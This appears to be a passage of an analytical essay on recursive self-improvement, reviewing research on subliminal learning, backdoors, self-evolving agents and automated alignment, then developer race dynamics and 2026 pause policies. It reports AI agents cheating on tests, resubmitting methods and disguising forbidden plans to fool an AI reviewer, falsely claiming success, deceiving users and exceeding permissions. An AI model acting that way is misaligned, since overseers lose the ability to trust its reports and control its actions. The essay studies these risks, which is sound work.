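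This arithmetic also assumes that a system either keeps or loses a behaviour, but the behaviour could decline gradually. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each successor loses 2% of the previous rate, the twentieth successor refuses about 66%. A developer could detect this decline early by giving every model the same test, but might get no such warning of a rare but complete failure.

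### Traits that pass through ordinary data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a trait to another through data that seemed unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal. If dangerous aims could spread the same way, a developer could read every training example and find nothing wrong.

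Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is real but fragile. For each experiment they trained a student on 10,000 number lists, then asked it 50 questions 100 times each. A small Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After learning from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in as many as 50.4%, but only when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, which told the model that it was Qwen. The figure was 19.9% when the instruction named ChatGPT instead, and 12.9% with no instruction.

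The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of training that saves computation by keeping a model's weights fixed and learning a small set of adjustments to add to them. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of adjustments, faded with too few or too many, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

This is fairly reassuring about the main training of a new model, in which developers adjust all the weights. But the effect isn't always small. When the instruction named ChatGPT in both training and testing, 97.9% of answers mentioned wolves. Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using a training service whose details OpenAI doesn't publish. A liking for wolves is much simpler than a tendency to deceive people, so it's unclear how easily the more worrying traits would spread.

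### Small faults with wider effects

Reward hacking means cheating to get a high score, for example by changing a test so that a broken program passes. Gong and colleagues cite Anthropic research from November 2025, which found that models that learned to reward hack in training could later misbehave more broadly when acting as agents.

The finding comes from the particular training settings Anthropic studied, so it doesn't mean every shortcut corrupts a model. But it makes careless grading a more serious problem, because a grader that overlooks one kind of cheating in programming might affect how the next model behaves in situations unrelated to programming.

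Later safety training might not remove a flaw in a new system. In an earlier experiment, Sleeper Agents, researchers trained models to behave badly when they encountered a particular trigger, and found that this behaviour could survive later safety training. Because the researchers introduced the flaw deliberately, the experiment is evidence that some flaws are hard to remove, but not of how often they arise.

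### Agents that became less safe as they improved

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to safety when agents improve themselves without anyone trying to corrupt them. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and kept notes on strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them, although its weights were the same in both cases.

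In another experiment, a system spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps it used for programming tasks. The new sequence, which looked harmless, generated three answers and then combined them or chose among them. The last step favoured detailed answers, so when a request was harmful, it tended to choose a more harmful answer.

The researchers tried to repair both agents with short instructions. They told the first to treat its notes as references instead of rules, and the second to consider safety when it compared answers.

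| Agent and measure | At first | After improving itself | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| With notes: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| With notes: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| With new steps: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| With new steps: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The repairs helped but didn't restore the original behaviour. A round of safety training on a model that had trained itself also helped only a little, raising its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. In a different test, agents had to decide whether to adopt outside software that contained hidden malicious code. A simple instruction to check whether the software was safe worked much better there, raising one model's refusal rate from about 7% to 69%.

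Safety could decline slowly or suddenly. Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps as the models trained on problems they had generated themselves, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. But a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 it was behaving much less safely. A developer who had tested only the first 50 rounds would have missed the decline.

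These experiments show that safe behaviour can disappear when nobody is protecting it. They are weaker evidence about what a careful developer could achieve, because most of the systems were built to perform better, not to stay safe, and most of the repairs were only a sentence or two long. The experiments also followed changes to one agent or model, and didn't have a model design and train an entirely new one.

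There is even less evidence about long chains. Among the self-improving systems that Pu and colleagues compare, one edited itself 15 times and another went through two cycles of training. Studies of systems that reuse their own improved methods have also focused much more on whether capability rises than on whether safe behaviour survives. So *p*, on which the arithmetic depends, is still unknown.

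### AI that repairs AI

Inheritance would be less worrying if AI could find and remove flaws faster than new ones appeared. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, and had Claude agents try to reduce each one in a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

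Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each method for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the program disqualified any method that clearly made the target model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

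A method's score on each test was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a result from 60% to 80% scored one half. The program then combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root. A zero on any test therefore made the overall score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the behaviour that was easiest to fix.

The leading methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including on a further test that the agents didn't know about. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, instead of several, their methods didn't generalise.

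Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the result suggests that AI can search through many plausible repairs very cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

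In another experiment, which was closer to a real handover, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 points against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

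So a model can improve the behaviour of a slightly stronger one. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the audit score itself, so 65% may overstate how well the improvement would carry over to real use. The experiment also stopped before the new model had extensive further training on other tasks, which might undo some of the improvement in a real development cycle.

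The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. A monitor found cheating behind 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewing it would approve it. The study did not report any of these attempts as a success. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that was caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, which also did the research, made the final decision on each suspected case.

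### Mistakes that look like good research

The ten behaviours suited this experiment because people had already worked out how to measure them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine the parts of alignment research where this isn't possible. They argue that automated research could lead a developer to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone.

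One possible plan is for each generation of AI to study how to align the next. This research leads to an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim. If the estimate is low enough, the developer uses the new system, which then helps to assess its successor. Such estimates could form part of a safety case.

Nobody can directly measure how a powerful system would behave when it had a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal. People can be consistently wrong about this, and an AI that learns from their approval may learn to produce research that convinces them. Any remaining errors will tend to be ones they don't notice.

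Combining the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if each paper is wrong exactly when the theory is wrong, the chance is 20%. Even if every paper reported its own uncertainty correctly, anyone who treated the errors as independent would be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

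Human researchers also share theories and make mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI, because copies of one model have more in common than a group of people do and can produce far more work than anyone has time to read. The copies may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, and the model being tested could then realise that it is in a test.

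On programming tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims success 29% of the time. These tasks are deliberately extreme, and people can usually catch such errors today. But the results suggest that models become less honest about their work when it is too hard for them, and some alignment research may be that hard.

In most sciences, later experiments correct mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and the belief did little harm before they abandoned it. But a developer might discover an alignment mistake only after starting to use a dangerous system, when it could be too late to correct. For the same reason, late repair did little to raise the chance that all twenty systems were sound.

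Bowkis and colleagues explain how a confident mistake could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Their argument doesn't contradict the results on the ten behaviours, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Neither side settles how many of the dangerous flaws in future systems will be ones that somebody has already learned to measure. Automated repair could do a lot to keep *p* high if most of them are, but the automated researchers will have no score to improve if the worst flaws are new.

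Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest training an AI to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation, using the history of earlier generations. They also want tools to turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. But they expect alignment research to have a further disadvantage, because some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on such failures would be much slower than their own, in which agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only 30 minutes to train. Capability could then improve faster than alignment, even with AI working on both.

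Conitzer has a more basic objection to automating all of alignment research. He argues that building the AI to do it would be people's last alignment work. If people then start the process and step away, the combined system is either aligned with humanity at that moment or it isn't. He allows for one possible exception, in which the AI faithfully simulates people and consults them. But nobody can do this yet, and a less faithful simulation would depend on what the AI had learned about people, which is part of what the developers already needed to get right.

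Conitzer's objection applies only when people stop taking part. He thinks getting some help from highly capable AI is a good idea. People who continue to set the tests and review surprising results still have chances to correct a mistake in the first system, although they are less likely to succeed if they can no longer follow the research.

### When the system is stronger than its checkers

In most of the experiments with automated researchers, the checker was far stronger than the system it checked. Claude Opus 4.8 was repairing models with a few billion parameters, and people could understand the failures in both. Even in the experiment with Sonnet 5, the gap was only two points, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if the new system were as far ahead of its checkers as Opus 4.8 is ahead of a small open model.

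Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can reliably test their methods only on systems weaker than people, because they can't otherwise tell whether a method has worked. Current models often make this easy by stating their intentions in their written reasoning or by deceiving people in obvious ways, but a stronger system might do neither. Gong and colleagues add that systems may behave differently when they expect a test, in which case more tests of the same kind would provide very little extra reassurance.

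Researchers can simulate part of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking non-experts to check AI research in a field where experts know the right answers, then measuring how much different methods of oversight help. They also suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another uses AI to find them. Such experiments could show which methods fail even under favourable conditions. They can't confirm that a method would work on research that no expert understands, because they depend on someone knowing the right answers.

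A good record with weaker systems could also be misleading. Suppose the chance of a failed handover starts at 0.1% and doubles each time because the system keeps moving further ahead of its checkers. The chance that the first five handovers all succeed is about 97%, but the chance that the first ten do is only 28%. After five successes, the developer would have a perfect record, but the sixth handover would have a 3.2% chance of failure and the tenth a 51% chance. It is unknown whether real handovers would become riskier at anything like this rate, so a developer would need fresh evidence each time the gap between the system and its checkers grew.

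## Whether competing developers would hold back

A company that stops to gather fresh evidence may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies might therefore all keep going, even if every one of them would prefer a slower pace. Whether they do depends on how the danger compares with the gain, and on how much danger a second company adds once the first has gone ahead.

### A game for two developers

At the FAR.AI meeting, some people described RSI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Others said this was the wrong model. To find out when the model fits, Conitzer set up a game in which two players each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts it gains 1. Each RSI process also does an expected harm *r* to each player, whoever started it. For example, if a process had a 15% chance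 of causing a disaster, and the disaster would harm each player by ten times the gain from starting, *r* would be 1.5.

If the harms add up, so that two processes do twice the harm of one, a player who starts RSI changes its own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. In this table, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The last column is for harms that don't add up.

| Who starts RSI | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 | *r* = 3/2, harms don't add up |
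|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, −1/2 | −2, −2 | −1/2, −1/2 |
| Only A | 3/4, −1/4 | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At *r* = 1/4, both players start RSI and both gain. At *r* = 3/4, each player is better off starting, but when both start, each gets −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 3/2, starting RSI hurts the player who does it more than it helps, so even a selfish player should hold back. So someone who thinks that RSI is extremely dangerous, and that the harms add up, can't explain a race as a Prisoner's Dilemma between players who agree with them.

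The same figures imply that partial progress on safety could leave everyone worse off, unless it brings *r* below 1/2 or comes with an agreement to wait. Reducing *r* from 3/2 to 3/4 makes each process half as dangerous, but it also makes starting RSI worthwhile for each player. Both then start it and get −1/2, whereas before neither would have started and both would have got 0.

A second RSI process might add no danger to the first, because perhaps RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. In that case, if *r* is below 1, both players start RSI and both gain, so there is no dilemma. But if *r* is 3/2, each player's best choice depends on what the other does. Starting RSI raises A's payoff from −3/2 to −1/2 if B has started, but lowers it from 0 to −1/2 if B has held back. Both starting and neither starting are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither player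 can do better by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

Conitzer compares competing AI developers to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one neighbour's candles are already burning, the other's add no danger, so the second neighbour might as well enjoy some too. He thinks it would be crazy to end up like this when both could leave the candles unlit. His best explanation is habit. Perhaps both neighbours always lit tiny candles, which were safe enough, and carried on when the shops had only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everybody pushing ahead.

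Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two versions. If the second process added half as much harm as the first, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when *r* is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, neither player should start RSI, whatever the other does.

Cooperation is easier in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma because nobody gains by cheating on an agreement to hold back. The players only need enough trust in each other, and they need less of it the more dangerous they both believe RSI to be. In the last column of the table, a player should hold back if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If *r* were 10, a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

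### What the game leaves out

Real developers disagree about *r*. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 5%, which makes its *r* 0.5, and B puts it at 15%. A starts RSI whatever B does. If a second developer wouldn't add to the harm, B then joins in even though it believes that RSI does more harm than good, so the more optimistic developer has in effect decided for both.

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one won't hold back. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance of all ten holding back would be only about 35%.

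The game also counts only the harm to the players, and the public is not one of them. A company that considered only its own losses could have a small *r* and go ahead even if the harm to everyone else far exceeded the benefit.

Conitzer assumes that a player neither gains nor loses from the other's success, and says that a different assumption wouldn't affect his argument. It wouldn't change what each player should do, since a player would suffer the same loss whether or not it started RSI itself. But it would affect whether both end up worse off racing than holding back. If each player lost 1/2 in business whenever the other started RSI, and the harms still added up as before, both would be worse off racing at any *r* above 1/4.

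Unlike players in a one-shot game, companies make a new decision with every model. That should help them cooperate, because a company that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to abandon the agreement too. Secrecy makes cooperation harder, because rivals may respond too late if a company can use a better model internally for months before anyone else knows.

Finally, *r* is assumed to be fixed, which Anthropic's chief executive would dispute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a careful company can make its rivals more careful too. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do, he writes, those companies become much more interested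 in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works well enough, a second developer could reduce the total danger instead of adding to it.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate. Companies could well copy one another's safeguards and still move too fast for any of the safeguards to work. Amodei's examples of influence on hiring show that a leading company does influence others, but not that this influence outweighs the acceleration.

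### Where companies draw the line

No single action starts recursive self-improvement, and a company could enter it gradually. Conitzer suggests that people could make starting it a clear decision by defining a red line. Companies' closest equivalent is a capability threshold, a level of ability or acceleration at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

Zinner explains that Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic (2026) clarified its definition of doubling in April after readers found the wording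 unclear.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a "High" threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its "Critical" threshold was a superhuman AI research scientist, or AI that produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI said it would halt development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two thresholds: a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates, and AI that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording may since have changed.

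The three companies could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether a threshold had been reached. A twofold speedup would meet Anthropic's threshold and arguably Google DeepMind's lower one, but fall far short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's higher one. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable for a company that fears a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it means the least careful developer could weaken the rules for the others.

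### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

For several years, Anthropic had a stricter rule than this. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and reassessing it. If the company could not be sure that a system beyond the threshold was safe, it would stop training.

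Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new policy replaced the automatic stop with more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

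*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change in a personal capacity, argues that the old pledge was never as firm as it seemed, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. A critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether Anthropic broke its promises and how much it had benefited from people believing them. It describes Holden Karnofsky as an advocate of the change who thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

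Conitzer's game helps clarify whether the executive was right. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back alone achieves little because the rival goes ahead anyway. At *r* = 3/4, the rival gains 1/4 and the company that kept its promise loses 3/4. In a Stag Hunt, a believable promise solves the problem, because a rival who is sure the other player will hold back does best by holding back too. Dropping the pledge was therefore reasonable if Anthropic's rivals thought the danger moderate, but a real loss if they thought it grave and didn't trust one another. It is unclear from the public statements which Anthropic believed.

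As a compromise between the two, a company can safely promise to stop if all the others do. In a Stag Hunt, this could be enough to start an agreement. By June, Anthropic had made a slowdown pledge of this kind, but Tech Trenches objected that a company never has to keep such a promise, because one of its rivals will always refuse.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress.

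When the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it was relying on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model by itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single released model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research was heading.

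It makes sense for a company to act on expectations, because if it waited for test scores to establish a faster trend, the research behind that trend would already be finished and it would always respond late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it removed its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's public report.

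Cotra thinks METR's observations are enough, without forecasts, to conclude that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by 15 July. Both views could be right, since Cotra was judging whether it had been crossed by October, after three more months of acceleration.

Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to slow down. Its policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to report faults through its bug-bounty programmes. The policy also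 recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

These measures address a serious danger. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that as Claude does more of its research, it might lose sight of parts of that work, and people might find those parts hard to understand or control. Better records would help with that. But the measures are mostly ways to monitor an acceleration, and a company can do that closely and still be unable to keep up.

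Anthropic made little effort to publicise the determination. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". If competitors learn from an amended paragraph in a prospectus that one of them has crossed a threshold, the threshold can't do much to coordinate them.

### The pauses of 2026

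Companies held back several times in 2026, mostly for safety or security reasons. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had the greatest effect. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents in which agents did more than they were allowed to.

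Amodei treated the attack as a warning to the whole industry. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned group of more capable agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

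Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came before the attack. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. This suggests that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. But a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it to develop the next one, so delaying a product doesn't necessarily delay recursive self-improvement.

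The next delay did affect development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it.

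Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's training delay because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin, and Anthropic decides for itself when the work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic released products as usual, including Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The delay wasn't news either, since Anthropic had already mentioned it in its prospectus of 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

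The date of that first mention also shows that Anthropic had chosen to delay the training at least two weeks before it determined that it had met its threshold. So the delay is evidence that the company can hold back, but not that the threshold made it do so.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors don't punish restraint such as a six-week delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes.

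### Fourteen days without the newest model

Anthropic also adopted a measure aimed directly at RSI. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments and doesn't commit to them permanently. The measures also include moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

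Two weeks is a substantial share of a development cycle. Going by the dates in The Indian Express, the three unreleased models that METR examined came only a month or two apart. But researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so under the rule they go without only the new model's improvements for two weeks.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that point by at most 84 days.

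The exemption for safety research also weakens the rule. Anthropic can use the new model immediately for work on alignment and security, and it decides which projects qualify. Much of this work also makes models more useful. For example, stopping a coding agent from cheating on its tests improves its alignment, but would probably also make it a better researcher. The rule does very little to slow progress, though it could still be worthwhile as a rehearsal, since a company that has never stopped using its best model may not know how to.

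### Amodei's proposals and the people who refused

Amodei's case for slowing down differs from earlier ones because it depends on the capabilities of current models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, which left safety researchers little to study. They now have plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

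In September, he proposed three steps. Each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing even if the others did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. He called the overall aim "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of an open letter he linked to.

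The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. If the companies are in a Stag Hunt, this support helps even without a binding agreement, because it gives each company some reason to expect that the others would prefer to hold back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma it helps much less, because a company gains by supporting a slowdown in public while racing in private.

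The refusals matter because companies may not be able to coordinate a slowdown alone. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law, for instance, generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit production. A president who opposes a slowdown can therefore prevent one that most of the leading companies say they want.

In November, Amodei suggested a legal speed limit on AI development. Like Ball, he distinguishes AI-assisted research from a closed loop, and he wants the limit to keep the loop from closing. According to Diario TI, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. If new models came out every month or two, companies would always be working with one that was at least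 a generation old. That would constrain them, although a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements unless the agency counted them together.

He would also have regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels until safety had improved to match. He gives no figures for these levels and would let the agency set them. Compliance would be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. This is again the problem of the most optimistic player, and a law is the obvious answer to it, at least within one country.

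Anthropic's business plan suggests the opposite. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the plan centers on "closing the loop", and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that, apart from admitting evaluators, the company did not intend to limit the pace of frontier development by itself. A month later, it took the small steps described above on its own, which was slightly more than it had told investors it would do, but its stated reason for racing hadn't changed.

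### How much time restraint could buy

The record of 2026 gives reasons for both hope and doubt about whether competing developers would hold back. Companies gave up weeks or months of progress in a fierce competition, and most leading developers endorsed a slower pace, all without any law requiring it. None of this would have happened in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the pauses were short, the companies judged for themselves when to end them, and no company is known to have kept waiting while a rival overtook it.

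The second view seems to me closer to the evidence. Companies have shown that they will hold back when it means giving up part of a lead or when their own systems have just embarrassed them, but they haven't yet shown that they will when it means losing the race. That prospect worries people like Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over it. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause suggests that it would rather not face that choice.

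Even if all American companies slowed down together, they might not gain enough time for safety research. Amodei wants an extra year or two for it, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the American companies slowed down, they would probably lose their lead before gaining that much time. He therefore also wants talks with China and continued chip export controls, which could lengthen the lead. But he rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

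Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China's leaders that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

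This plan treats the contest between the United States and China as something like a Stag Hunt, in which one side can change the other's choice by holding back first. It would work best if China's leaders also believed that the dangers of recursive self-improvement outweighed its benefits. If they thought the danger was moderate, a US pause would give them time to catch up. But with a lead of 6 to 12 months, the United States could probably wait a few months to find out how China would respond.

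## What would justify confidence that it is done responsibly

The decision to end a pause needs a better reason than that enough time has passed. The reason people usually give is that developers will act responsibly. This assurance combines four claims: developers know how to automate AI research safely, they want to do it safely, they can stop if something goes wrong, and outsiders can check. Evidence for one claim may not support the others, since a company may sincerely want a safe model without knowing how to make one.

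| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know how | They predict how a new model will misbehave, and the predictions hold up in use | Serious failures of a kind that no test looked for |
| They want to | They accept a large loss, such as falling behind a rival, for the sake of safety | They ignore warnings in order to keep to a schedule |
| They can stop | Surprise drills halt all the relevant work, even when a model tries to continue | A stop order fails, or nobody notices the problem in time to give one |
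| Outsiders can check | Evaluators see what staff see and publish findings the company dislikes | The company chooses what evaluators see or removes their evidence |

### What the record of 2026 supports

Developers have so far learned from failures more often than they have foreseen them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, added new tests and monitoring, and then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is good evidence that the company can learn to catch a failure it has already seen, but doing RSI responsibly also requires catching some failures the first time.

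OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on security and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. It now thinks the responsible course is to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

It is harder to judge whether developers want to act safely, because statements of caution are easy to make. OpenAI's chief scientist urged "extreme caution" over rapidly improving AI (Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*, 2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

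Decisions that go against a company's commercial interests are better evidence. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it deceived users more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described this as the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. A company would cancel such a product even if it cared only about its customers.

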